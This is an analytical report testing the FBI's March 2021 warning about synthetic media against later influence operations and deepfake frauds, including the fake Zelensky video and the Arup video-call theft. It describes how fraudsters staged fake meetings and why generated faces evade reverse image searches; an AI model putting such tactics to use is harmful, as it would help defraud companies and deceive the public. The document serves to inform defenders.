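# The FBI's March 2021 warning about malicious synthetic media, and how its forecast held up

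## What the notice said and how its forecast can be tested

On 10 March 2021, the Cyber Division of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) sent American companies a warning about synthetic media, Private Industry Notification 210310-001. Its central forecast, quoted by Sewell (2021) in *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations*, was that malicious actors "almost certainly will leverage synthetic content for cyber and foreign influence operations" over the following 12 to 18 months. The FBI used "synthetic content" to mean generated or manipulated images, video, audio and text. An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to sway public opinion, often through fake accounts. The 18 months ended on 10 September 2022, so the forecast can now be compared with events.

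*Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016), a joint guide by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the departments of Homeland Security, Defense and Justice, describes two of the formats the FBI uses to warn businesses. A Private Industry Notification provides context about a threat, such as the methods attackers use. A FLASH report provides technical data for immediate action against an attack already under way. Because a notification doesn't require an attack in progress, it can warn about threats the FBI expects in the future.

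The FBI coordinated the notice with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the arm of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks. The FBI also explained, as Sewell reported, that it can investigate synthetic content that is malicious and "attributed to foreign actors or is otherwise associated with criminal activities". That excludes parody, and presumably any domestic political fakery that breaks no law. The law firm WilmerHale told clients in *FBI Warns Companies of "Almost Certain" Threats from Deepfakes* that the warning was a first on deepfakes.

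### The technology in early 2021

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen or a person who does not exist. Many face swaps use an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves, which The Debrief's *FBI Warns Imminent Deepfake Attacks "Almost Certain"* explained. The encoder compresses a picture into a short numerical summary of features such as the face and posture. The decoder, trained on the target person, then rebuilds a picture from that summary, so that an actor's performance appears with the target's face.

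Generative adversarial networks (GANs) improve the quality of synthetic media. *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020) describes the method as a contest between two networks, a generator that produces fakes and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real examples. The result of each round trains both networks, so the generator gets better at making fakes and the discriminator gets better at catching them. When training goes well, people struggle to recognize the output as fake. The website thispersondoesnotexist.com shows visitors realistic portraits of people who don't exist, and the FBI used one of these pictures in its notice to point out the signs of a fake.

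A fake still image of a face was thus free in March 2021, but good fake video still took a lot of time and skill. A few weeks before the notice, three deepfake clips of Tom Cruise drew more than 11 million views on TikTok. Kahn (2021), in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*, interviewed their maker, the Belgian effects artist Chris Ume. "Normal consumers cannot do what I did," Ume said. He trained free software on 13,000 images of Cruise and then on another 5,000 to 6,000, which took about two months. Each short clip then took two or three days to generate and another 24 hours to check frame by frame and repair. Ume also had the help of Miles Fisher, an impersonator who already looked and sounded like Cruise.

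The clips got past some commercial detection software, though analysts examining them by hand still found flaws. Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, called them a new category of deepfake in an interview that was the basis for Michigan Public's *Slick Tom Cruise Deepfakes Signal That Near Flawless Forgeries May Be Here* (2021). But Kahn also noted that little of this had reached politics. Influence campaigns had used generated profile pictures, but their few attempts at video had mostly failed to convince anyone.

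### Five claims of unequal weight

The FBI made at least five claims in the notice. CyberScoop's *FBI alert warns of Russian, Chinese use of deepfake content* quoted claims (a), (c) and (e), and WilmerHale quoted claim (d).

- (a) Foreign actors already use synthetic content in influence campaigns. The FBI pointed to private research on Russian and Chinese-language accounts with generated faces.
- (b) Malicious actors almost certainly will use it for cyber and foreign influence operations within 12–18 months.
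- (c) Foreign and criminal actors will use it "increasingly" for spearphishing (a deceptive message tailored to one target to obtain access, data or money) and for social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security.
- (d) A new kind of attack, business identity compromise (BIC), in which criminals invent corporate personas or imitate real employees, will likely have "very significant financial and reputational impacts" on its victims.
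- (e) People now meet material taken out of context more often than synthesized material, but this "will likely change" as the technology advances.

Claim (b) made the headlines and risked the least. If (a) was correct, the influence half of (b) was true on the day of issue, and foreign actors only had to carry on. The cyber half asked for a little more. Still, the FBI set no minimum number of attacks and no level of harm, so one criminal with one generated photograph would satisfy it. The definition makes things easier again. WaterISAC's *FBI PIN* (2021), a summary for water utilities, gave it as a broad spectrum of "generated or manipulated" content, which on a literal reading takes in a retouched photograph. (Sewell reported that the FBI stressed material made with machine learning, and that is the sensible reading.)

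The other forecasts are worth testing because they could have failed even with deepfakes in daily use. Criminals might have tried the tools and gone back to ordinary email, or BIC might have remained rare. But none of these forecasts includes a number, and "increasingly" gives a direction without a starting point. In WilmerHale's paraphrase of (d), synthetic content "may" feature in such attacks and would then "likely" do serious damage, so even a complete absence of BIC would not strictly refute the claim.

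Claim (e) has no date, and its first readers disagreed about what it predicted. CyberScoop took the FBI to mean that deepfakes would soon overtake out-of-context material, while Sewell took it to mean only that the public would increasingly run into synthesized content. The quoted sentence fits Sewell's weaker reading at least as well, because it doesn't include the word "soon" and the trend could change without deepfakes overtaking out-of-context material.

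### How certain, and by when

American intelligence agencies attach percentages to phrases like "almost certainly". In Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), "almost certain(ly)" means 95–99%, "very likely" 80–95% and "likely" 55–80%.

It is less clear whether the FBI had this scale in mind in March 2021. The directive exempts purely law enforcement information and covers only the intelligence mixed in with it, and a warning to companies about both foreign propaganda and fraud is close to the line between the two. The bureau certainly knew the scale, because it had appended a chart of the same terms to an intelligence assessment on attacks against police (FBI, 2017). None of the press and legal accounts of the 2021 notice mentions such a chart. So 95–99% is a reasonable reading of "almost certainly" here, though not an established one. Readers without a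 chart may also take the phrase to mean a lower probability, since analysts and policy staff in a CIA survey both put it at about 90%.

The exact figure matters little, because a single outcome can hardly distinguish a very confident forecast from a fairly confident one. ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) had already stated that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes" in influence campaigns against the United States and its allies. On the official scale, "probably" means 55–80%. Using the middle of each band, the FBI gave the event a probability of 0.97 and ODNI gave it 0.675, so if the event happened, the outcome would favour the FBI's figure by a factor of only about 1.4. This comparison also treats the two forecasts as if they were about the same thing, although ODNI had set no deadline.

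Under a more useful standard in the directive, analysts should be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome. Claim (b) gives a likelihood and a deadline but leaves the nature of the outcome almost entirely open. Claims (c), (d) and (e) describe more definite outcomes but have no deadline, unless one assumes that the deadline in (b) also applies to them.

The forecast's deadline also confused news outlets. CyberScoop wrote that the FBI expected the attacks "in the coming weeks". ExecutiveGov wrote "in the coming months" and softened "almost certainly" to "likely". Biometric Update's *Deepfakes were scoffed at last year; FBI issues a warning this year* placed a serious campaign a year to 18 months away. The FBI's phrase "in the next 12–18 months" naturally means any time up to the end of that period, which gives a window from 10 March 2021 to 10 September 2022. On Biometric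 Update's reading, only the last six months count, starting on 10 March 2022. A case from those six months fits both readings, so it is better evidence than one from the summer of 2021.

On 28 June 2022 the FBI announced that fraudsters were using deepfakes in online job interviews. WilmerHale's *FBI Warns That Scammers Are Using Deepfakes to Apply for Sensitive Jobs* (2022), published within those six months, said this "validates" the earlier warning. The announcement supports the cyber half of (b), but it gives no figure for losses and no comparison with earlier years, so (c) and (d) stay open. WilmerHale also sells advice on deepfake risk, and its evidence came from the bureau that made the forecast.

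### What earlier forecasters got wrong

The FBI had reason to be careful, because similar warnings had just failed to come true. Before the 2020 presidential election, politicians, academics and security executives warned that deepfakes could tip the result. Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, collected about a dozen of these warnings and concluded that malicious political deepfakes had not affected the vote. A year before the election, the security company Nisos had taken the minority view, writing that it did not expect deepfakes to be widely used in disinformation campaigns in the near term.

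Meneses argues that the alarm about deepfakes helped prevent the harm people feared. Social networks banned deceptive deepfakes, California and Texas passed laws against them, and the public grew warier. The difficulty of the technology also limited their use. If Meneses is right, the FBI's forecast is also harder to test, because companies that heed a warning may prevent what it predicts and so make it look wrong.

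The stronger explanation seems to be the one experts gave NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried: lies, crude edits and memes were already working. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?* had given the same reason during the campaign. It is also hard to credit the platforms with much deterrence, because Meneses's own material shows that the winning program in Facebook's detection contest missed more than a third of the deepfakes in the test set.

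Whether those forecasts failed also depends on which kinds of fakes are counted. The forecasters mostly had fake videos of candidates in mind. CyberScoop noted that a Russian troll farm had used generated faces on its accounts before that same election, and the FBI's definition includes such faces.

In March 2021, people also compared the notice with a May 2020 panel. The NATO StratCom COE, a strategic communications centre in Riga, had invited Tim Hwang, who then ran an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT, and the Russia specialist Keir Giles. According to Biometric Update's *NATO gets soothing message about deepfakes, but…*, they argued for calm on the grounds that no such attacks had happened yet, detection would keep pace, and people would not be fooled. Hwang added that a deepfake campaign would cost tens of thousands of dollars, while ordinary social media manipulation was cheaper.

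A year later Biometric Update overstated the case by presenting the FBI's notice as a reversal by a related government body. The centre is outside NATO's military command structure, and neither speaker dismissed the threat. Giles worried that a campaign could spread believable avatars of invented people around the world at almost no cost. In his paper for the centre, Hwang called the threat real but "somewhat narrower than is frequently portrayed", and expected disinformation campaigns to adopt machine learning at some point. Claim (b) does not contradict that assessment.

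Hwang and the FBI do disagree about who would cause the trouble. Hwang argued that fakes from popular apps would become less of a threat as they spread, because every widely used tool leaves plenty of samples for training detectors. In Hwang's view, the danger lay in a few custom-made fakes that a well-funded actor would hold back for a critical moment. The FBI, in (c) and (d), expected growing use by criminals as well as states. Hwang's argument holds only if somebody runs a detector on the content, which is plausible on a large social network but much less so for a private email or a video call, where BIC would take place.

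### What the evidence has to show

A case counts as evidence for the forecast only if the synthetic media was used within the forecast window. The publication date can mislead, since investigators may describe a campaign long after it ran.

Someone must also have shown that the content was synthetic, because people sometimes mistake genuine footage for deepfakes. CyberScoop reported that some of the rioters at the US Capitol in January 2021 suggested that Donald Trump's concession speech was a deepfake. Meneses describes a more serious case from Gabon in 2019, where soldiers attempted a coup after deciding that a video of President Ali Bongo was fake. Bongo later confirmed that it was real.

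Those two conditions are enough for (b). Claim (c) also requires that the use of synthetic media for spearphishing and social engineering has become more common, and the available baseline is poor. PYMNTS's *FBI Warns Of Deepfake Content From Russia, China* cited a count by the firm Deeptrace of nearly 14,700 deepfake videos online in November 2019, up from about 8,000 in December 2018. But a 2019 report from Sensity, which tracks such material, found that more than 90% of it was nonconsensual pornography, so a rising total is weak evidence of more fraud or propaganda. Complaints to the FBI are a more relevant measure, but they can rise simply because the bureau asks for them, as it did in the notice. Testing (d) requires losses that can be traced to synthetic impersonation, and testing (e) requires a count of real pictures with false captions to compare with the count of fakes.

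## Foreign influence operations: fake faces, fake speeches and their effect

Claim (a), that foreign actors were already using synthetic content, was correct when the FBI made it. Graphika, a social media analysis firm, had published reports in 2020 on both networks that CyberScoop named as the bureau's examples, one pro-Chinese and one Russian. Neither network had tried anything as ambitious as the Tom Cruise clips.

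### The cases from 2020

Graphika named the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon because it mixed political posts with spam about scenery, poetry and sports. *Spamouflage Goes to America*, by Nimmo, François and colleagues, describes the network's activity in the summer of 2020. Some accounts posted clumsy English-language videos attacking American policy, and other fake accounts liked, shared and praised them to simulate an audience. Several of the commenters used GAN-generated faces as profile pictures, which the network had not done before. The simulation was poor. One video about the closure of China's consulate in Houston had ten views on YouTube but 53 likes. Nimmo and colleagues found no sustained engagement by real users. Twitter had tied the network's earlier activity to Chinese state actors, but Graphika could not connect the network to the government.

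The Russian case was a small news site called PeaceData, aimed at left-wing readers. Facebook attributed it to people associated with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll farm, after a tip from the FBI, so the bureau knew the case first-hand. Nimmo, François and colleagues concluded in *IRA Again* that all six of the site's invented staff members had GAN-generated faces. The operators also hired real freelance writers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. PeaceData published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, but its English Facebook page had only 198 likes. The Arabic page had 14,000, many of them probably fake. One post got eight likes on 19 May, and nearly the same post got more than 9,600 the next day. A sister site, NAEBC, also had editors with generated faces, according to Graphika.

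Fake journalists reached more people than either network because publications and public figures spread their work. The Daily Beast uncovered at least 19 fake writers who had placed more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 publications, praising the United Arab Emirates and criticizing Qatar, Turkey and Iran. None of their Twitter accounts had more than a few dozen followers, but a co-founder of Students for Trump shared one article with almost a million followers, and a French senator praised another. Generated faces contributed little to this reach, as only a handful of the personas seem to have had them, and editors also accepted articles from the rest, who used stolen photographs.

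Reuters' *Deepfake used to attack activist couple shows new disinformation frontier* (2020) describes a similar writer, "Oliver Taylor", supposedly a student in Birmingham. Taylor had accused a London academic and his wife of being "known terrorist sympathizers", which they deny. The academic had helped start a lawsuit against the spyware company NSO. Reuters could not establish who was behind Taylor, so this may not have been a foreign operation. The articles drew little attention online, but an editor at the Times of Israel saw another possible harm, that editors might become less willing to publish unknown writers.

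### What a generated face does for a fake account

An operator running a fake account as, say, a student in Edinburgh needs a photo, because the account looks empty without one. A stolen or stock photograph already exists elsewhere online, so anyone suspicious can use a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture, to find the same face under another name. The operators in the Daily Beast's investigation had mirrored and cropped their stolen photos to defeat such searches.

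A GAN portrait has no original, so a reverse image search finds nothing. Dan Brahmy, whose company sells tools for detecting such images, told Reuters that investigators were looking for a needle in a haystack, "except the needle doesn't exist". The faces also belong to no one, so nobody will complain about their use, according to Ben Nimmo, who had moved from Graphika to Facebook's parent company Meta and was quoted in *AI-generated fake faces have become a hallmark of online influence operations* (Bond, 2022). Because websites provide these faces for free, every account in a network can have its own.

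Investigators can still see suspicious behaviour by accounts with generated faces, such as when fifty accounts appear in the same week, post identical sentences, and like videos that hardly anyone has watched. The faces may even draw attention, because early GAN portraits shared flaws that trained observers soon recognize. Nimmo told Bond that operators who thought they were hiding were actually "throwing up another signal".

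Generated faces are probably more useful for approaching a few chosen people than for faking a crowd. NATO StratCom COE (2019) examined "Katie Jones", a LinkedIn persona with a generated face. Several well-informed people accepted the persona's invitations. The centre attributed this partly to LinkedIn, where accepting a stranger's invitation is normal and few people investigate a new contact.

### How common the faces became

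At the end of 2019, Graphika and DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics group, documented the first large-scale use of generated faces they knew of, in a network that had dozens of them. *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) reports that more than two-thirds of the networks Meta removed between January and November 2022 had accounts with likely GAN faces. "Coordinated inauthentic behavior" is Meta's term for networks of fake accounts that work together to mislead people. Nimmo and Agranovich, both Meta officials, describe a "rapid rise" since 2019, which fits the series of firsts that Graphika recorded in 2020.

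That figure is weaker evidence about foreign operations than it seems. Two-thirds of the networks Meta had removed since 2017 aimed wholly or partly at people in their own country. If the mix was similar in 2022, domestic networks alone could account for nearly all of the GAN faces. The figure also covers more than two months after the forecast window closed, and it counts networks with few generated faces the same as networks with many.

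The count also does not measure how effective the faces were. Nimmo and Agranovich write that the faces did not help networks evade enforcement, because Meta looks for suspicious behaviour rather than suspicious photographs. This is plausible, given how little the faces had concealed in 2020. But Meta can report only on the networks it caught, and it has an interest in saying that its defences work.

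Foreign cases with known dates are therefore better evidence for claim (b). *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) announced the removal of a network from Belarus. The network's main activity began in October 2021, according to a passage from Meta that Hack Liberty quotes. Its operators posed as journalists and activists, mostly from Poland and Lithuania, and criticized Poland and its border guards. Some of the accounts had faces likely generated by GANs. Meta's *December 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) describes an Iranian network of 134 accounts, some of which also had likely GAN faces. Its operators posed as locals in Scotland and England and tried to contact policymakers.

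A third case came from the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In a statement in the AI Incident Database, Meta described fake personas posing as people in Kyiv, including news editors and a former aviation engineer, whose faces were probably AI-generated. The personas promoted websites claiming that the West was betraying Ukraine, and Meta found links to people in Russia and the Donbas.

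Any one of these three cases satisfies the influence half of (b) on the natural reading of the deadline, but all of them happened too early to count under Biometric Update's narrower one.

### The fake surrender of 16 March 2022

On March 16, 2022, with just under six months left in the forecast window, hackers broke into the Ukrainian television channel Ukraine 24 and made its news ticker show a fake message from President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons. A deepfake video of Zelensky with a similar message appeared the same day. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* traced it to a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel, which had shared a file created two hours earlier. Users then spread the video on VKontakte, Russia's equivalent of Facebook.

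The Zelensky deepfake failed almost at once. Ukraine's government had already warned its soldiers not to believe reports that the president would capitulate. Ukraine 24 said it had been hacked and added, as translated in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack*, "we have repeatedly warned about this". The video was also very bad. *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* (Hetzner and Kahn, 2022) described a familiar head on a pale, motionless body. Zelensky responded with a real video, and Meta removed the fake from its platforms and alerted other companies.

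This case is about as strong as a single piece of evidence for (b) can be. Its date is firm and falls inside the window on both readings, and nobody seriously disputes that the video was synthetic. It also combined an influence operation with a cyber intrusion, although the hackers didn't need the deepfake to get in. Ukraine 24 blamed "enemy hackers" and pro-Kremlin accounts spread the video, but neither fact is enough to identify its maker, who remains uncertain.

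The fake Zelensky video is weak evidence that political deepfakes don't work, because Zelensky was alive, free and in constant contact with the public, and his audience was expecting a fake like this. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, warned Hetzner and Kahn against assuming that later attempts would be so badly made. Even this crude fake left some room for doubt. DFRLab found Russian commenters who supposed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation, then changed his mind and denied it was real.

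### From portraits to whole personas

After the forecast window closed, operators moved to better tools. DFRLab's *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025) describes a shift from GANs to diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture that matches a written description. The popular GAN website gave visitors a random head and shoulders, while a diffusion model lets an operator choose the person's age, clothes and surroundings, and put almost the same person in several pictures.

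Late in 2023, a network promoting the president of the COP28 climate summit used such portraits, showing women in front of Emirati landmarks. More than 100 accounts in a 2024 campaign by the Israeli marketing firm STOIC had lifelike portraits made with diffusion models. Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid for the campaign, according to press investigations that DFRLab cites. A pro-Russian campaign in Moldova was less careful and left the image generator's watermark in the corner of its profile photos. In Kenya, fake pictures of protesters carrying Russian flags worked more like political cartoons and don't seem to have been meant as believable photographs.

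Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that every influence network it describes had used generative AI in some form. Meta calls this a meaningful shift from even a year before. The finding is only loosely comparable with the 2022 figure, which covered only GAN profile photos, because it also includes text, graphics and video.

Five of these networks show how little the sophistication of the AI has to do with the size of the following:

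| Origin and main target | How the operators used AI | Followers of Pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, aimed at France | Matching photos and videos of invented people, with biographies and research articles | about 200 | about 200 |
| Russia, aimed at Armenia | Profile photos and videos of the same invented people | about 9,600 | about 10,400 |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | Articles on fake news sites | about 15,200 | none given |
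| Iran, aimed at several African countries | Polished graphics | about 12,800 | about 4,200 |
| Israel, a firm working for hire in several countries | Comments written in bulk by automated accounts | about 32,500 | about 248,000 |

The first network was the most elaborate. Its operators invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", with an index of national sovereignty, and spent about $6,400 on advertising, but hardly anyone followed it. The Israeli firm used a much simpler method and had by far the largest following. Its automated accounts wrote relevant comments under its main accounts' posts so that the platforms would show those posts to more people. Follower counts are a weak measure of influence because operators can buy or create followers, and this firm's method was to fake popularity.

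Some foreign networks attract many followers. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* reports that about 79,400 accounts followed an Iranian network whose operators posed as activists and students in American cities. Meta (2025) removed another network, a Chinese one aimed at Myanmar, Taiwan and Japan, before it could build a real audience. Some of its accounts had photos that were likely AI-made.

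Meta still finds these networks through their behaviour and technical traces. In most of the cases it reviewed, forensic analysis could still distinguish AI video from real footage. The company expects scale to matter more than quality. That seems right, because one operator can now run conversations that once required an office full of people, and individual comments don't have to be especially good.

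### The elections of 2024

Before 2024, a year of national elections in the United States, India, Indonesia, Britain and elsewhere, people again feared that a fake video would swing a result. Recorded Future (2024), a security company, found deepfakes impersonating public figures in more than 38 countries within a year. Thirty of those countries had held elections or would soon hold them. Some of the fakes were frauds with no political purpose.

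*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that the expected catastrophe did not arrive. Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively changed an election. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users exposed most of the fakes, and automated detectors played little part. Raza thinks researchers prepared for the wrong threat. Of 389 detection papers that each focused on a particular kind of deepfake, 276 dealt with videos of public figures, while most of the harm came from sexual images of private people and from fraud.

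Raza deliberately limits the argument to video, because that was what researchers had prepared for. The nearest counterexample is a fake audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, which appeared in September 2023 during the media silence before a parliamentary election. Zelensky had been able to answer within hours and on every channel, but Šimečka's side had to answer while the news media were restricted. Fact-checkers flagged the recording, but how many votes it changed, if any, remains unknown. Raza says only that where synthetic media has plausibly affected a result, it has been audio.

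Few pieces of propaganda of any kind could be shown to have decided an election. A video might mislead thousands of voters, or make them doubt genuine footage, without detectably changing the result. Raza's finding therefore rules out a decisive effect but leaves open how much damage the fakes did on a smaller scale.

One objection, already present in Meneses's account of 2020, is that the preparations may have prevented the disaster. Raza finds little support for this. People caught the known fakes, the platforms' reports don't describe detectors in use anywhere near the necessary scale, and nobody has produced a dangerous fake that a detector stopped in time. This evidence answers the claim that detection software saved the elections, but it is a weaker reply to Meneses, who also credited public wariness. In Ukraine, a warning beforehand probably helped. Raza takes more seriously the objection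 that the disaster may be late, and accepts that the 2028 elections could be different.

The FBI did not predict that deepfakes would swing elections, so none of this counts against it. Foreign operators did keep trying. Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024) reported that Spamouflage had returned before the American vote, and Graphika judged some of its political content "almost certainly AI-generated". According to Fortune (2024), a video mocking Joe Biden from an account posing as American reached 1.5 million views, while many of the network's other accounts attracted little attention. The network had been posting since 2019, so one success in five years may be due more to persistence than to AI.

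### Fakes and real pictures out of context

Claim (e), the expected shift from out-of-context material to synthetic material, is about what the public sees. Influence operators' growing use of AI is some evidence for this shift but doesn't prove it, because even if every operator used AI, synthetic material could still be rare in the average person's feed.

*Beyond Disinformation*, a survey of research on online deception, cites a study that found fake profile images in more than 60 of the influence operations in Twitter's archive.

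Such faces were scarce among ordinary accounts. *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024) estimates from a random sample of 254,275 active Twitter users that between 0.021% and 0.044% had a GAN face, or roughly 50 to 110 accounts in the sample. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) cites another study, of nearly 15 million profile pictures, that put the share of generated ones at 0.052%. These figures cover only profile pictures, and a single account can reach a great many people.

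Operators who use AI still find genuine material useful too. One Russian network in Meta's 2026 report promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy, alongside flattering pieces it had placed on pay-to-play news sites. Another filled its Hungarian pages with legitimate news for months before switching to propaganda. Both count as networks that used AI, although much of what their followers saw was real.

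Claim (e) has held up on Sewell's weaker reading, that the public would increasingly encounter synthesized content. In 2023, for example, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon went viral, and DFRLab notes that the verified account of the Russian state broadcaster RT shared it. CyberScoop's stronger reading, that fakes would overtake out-of-context material, is still unproven, because counts of networks or profile photos don't show which kind of material people see more often.

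## Fraud and intrusion against businesses

The FBI's claims about spearphishing and social engineering (c) and business identity compromise, or BIC (d), gave companies more reason to worry than propaganda did. Both claims have come true in individual cases, one of them spectacular, but it is much harder to establish how common they are.

### From a stolen mailbox to an imitated person

Business email compromise (BEC) is a fraud in which a criminal takes over or imitates a business email account to redirect payments. For example, the criminal might break into the chief executive's mailbox and ask someone in finance for an urgent transfer to a new account. The employee pays because the request comes from the right address. BEC was already a large crime when the FBI issued its notice. WilmerHale cites an FBI figure of $2.4 billion in losses for 2021.

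An employee can stop a fraud like this by phoning the chief executive, because the criminal controls only the executive's mailbox. BIC could remove that protection, because a criminal who can imitate the executive's voice and face may not need the mailbox.

The name "business identity compromise" (BIC) hardly caught on. BISI's *Deepfake Attacks on Businesses* uses it, but CISA, which had worked on the notice with the FBI, later divided the threat into impersonating executives to manipulate a brand, impersonation for money, and impersonation to gain access (Gregory, 2025). The FBI seems to have dropped the term too. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which counts complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, doesn't list BIC as a crime type. Instead, the definition of business email compromise now extends to phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

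This makes (d) harder to test. If a criminal imitates a finance chief on a video call, the loss probably ends up in the BEC total with thousands of ordinary email frauds.

### Voice clones before the notice

Criminals used this attack before it had a name. In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy company took a call from what sounded like his boss at the German parent company, who told him to pay a Hungarian supplier €220,000 (about $243,000) within an hour. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, and he paid. The criminals called again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for more. He refused because no reimbursement had arrived and the third call came from an Austrian number. South China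 Morning Post's *In AI first, voice-mimicking software used in a major heist* quotes a later email in which he called the original request "rather strange".

The evidence that software produced the voice is weak. It comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the company's insurer, who believed the criminals had used a commercial product. Kirsch tried such a product on his own voice and found the result convincing, but that shows only that a clone was possible. Investigators identified no suspects, and a good human mimic might also have fooled the executive.

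A far larger fraud took place in January 2020. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes an American court filing about it. A branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the company's director and said the company was about to buy another business. Emails from the supposed director and a lawyer supported the story, and the manager transferred $35 million. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates concluded that the criminals had used "deep voice" technology to simulate the director. They counted at least 17 people in the scheme and traced about $416,000 of the money to American accounts.

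Forbes, which had found the filing, corrected its story in May 2023 to make clear that the victim was a Japanese company whose branch manager was in Hong Kong. Several accounts, including BISI's, instead describe the victim as a bank.

*The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (2020), published three months before the notice, reports that criminals had also used deepfakes to deceive three finance chiefs, according to the security company Symantec, for undisclosed sums. It also cites a prediction by the research firm Forrester that deepfake fraud would cost $250 million by the end of 2020. The two cases with known losses come to about $35 million, nearly all of it from one fraud. The FBI was therefore predicting the spread of an attack that had already worked and could cause large losses in a single fraud.

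### Fake meetings and fake applicants

In February 2022, eleven months into the forecast window, the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* warned about frauds that used online meetings. As in ordinary business email compromise, a criminal first takes over the mailbox of a chief executive or finance director. The criminal then invites employees to a virtual meeting, where they see a still picture of the executive and hear either nothing or "deep fake" audio. The criminal claims that the video or sound isn't working and gives payment instructions in the meeting's chat or a later email.

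Because they blamed a faulty camera, the criminals did not have to fake a moving face, which had taken Chris Ume months for the Tom Cruise clips. The FBI also described two methods that need no synthetic media. Criminals used stolen employee accounts to listen in on meetings and learn how a business worked, or they posed as a chief executive and emailed payment instructions, claiming to be stuck in a meeting.

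These complaints came in from 2019 through 2021, so fewer than ten of the 36 months fall inside the forecast window. The FBI did not say how many victims had heard fake audio, or when. Some probably heard it after 10 March 2021, but the announcement doesn't establish that.

The FBI's June 2022 announcement, *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*, fits the forecast's timing better. ("PII" is personally identifiable information, such as names and dates of birth.) The FBI reported an increase in complaints about applicants for remote jobs in programming, databases and other technical work. Some of the jobs gave access to customer records or company databases. During online interviews, applicants' lip movements did not quite match the voice, and coughs or sneezes were out of step with the picture. Background checks showed that some applicants had given another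 person's details.

Despite the headline, the FBI attributed the mismatch to "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes". An accomplice speaking off camera or a poor connection could have the same effect. WilmerHale left out this uncertainty when it told clients that the announcement validated the earlier warning.

That reading is reasonable for (c). A false applicant is trying to get past a company's security by deceiving its staff, and the FBI reported that complaints were rising, though it did not say from what number. The case for BIC is weaker because the FBI had defined it as inventing corporate personas or imitating existing employees. A stranger who applies for a job under a stolen name does neither, at least until the company hires him.

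The FBI has not become more certain since. Its annual report for 2025 describes the interviews in almost the same words, including "potentially", and adds that these applicants generally seem to want access to private networks rather than money. The same passage gives losses of almost $13 million from AI-related employment scams, but this is probably a poor measure of the harm from fake applicants. The FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against individuals who believe they have a legitimate job, so the figure should mostly reflect job seekers' losses.

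Hong Kong police had firmer evidence of synthetic media in a smaller case. *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes a syndicate suspected of using stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for online loans from finance companies. Police arrested nine people in August 2023. The frauds involved HK$200,000 (about $26,000) and ran from September 2022 to July 2023, so they began in the last days of the forecast window or just after it.

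### The Arup fraud

The case that best fits the FBI's description of BIC happened in January 2024 at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm. It went roughly as follows:

1. A finance employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a confidential transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first.
2. The criminals invited him to a group video call. Police told reporters that everyone else on the call was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The criminals had taken video and audio of the real people from YouTube and prepared the deepfakes in advance.
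3. The fake finance chief spent most of the call giving instructions and then ended it in a hurry, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. Because the criminals were playing a recording, the employee never had a real conversation with anyone.
4. The criminals sent more instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, for a total of HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.
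5. He raised the matter with headquarters and discovered the fraud, as Dezeen reported. Police received a report on 29 January.

The criminals needed the video only to overcome the suspicion that the email had aroused. After that, ordinary messages were enough. They had improved on the static picture of 2022, but they still avoided any live exchange in which the employee might ask an awkward question.

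In the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025), Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, said that the criminals had not compromised any of the firm's systems and called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". In the older kind of BEC, by contrast, the criminal breaks into a mailbox. Out of curiosity, Greig also tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. The attempt took about 45 minutes, and the result wasn't very convincing.

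The fraud came about 16 months after the forecast window closed, so it can't count as evidence for claim (b), but claim (d) has no deadline, and a $25.6 million loss is very significant.

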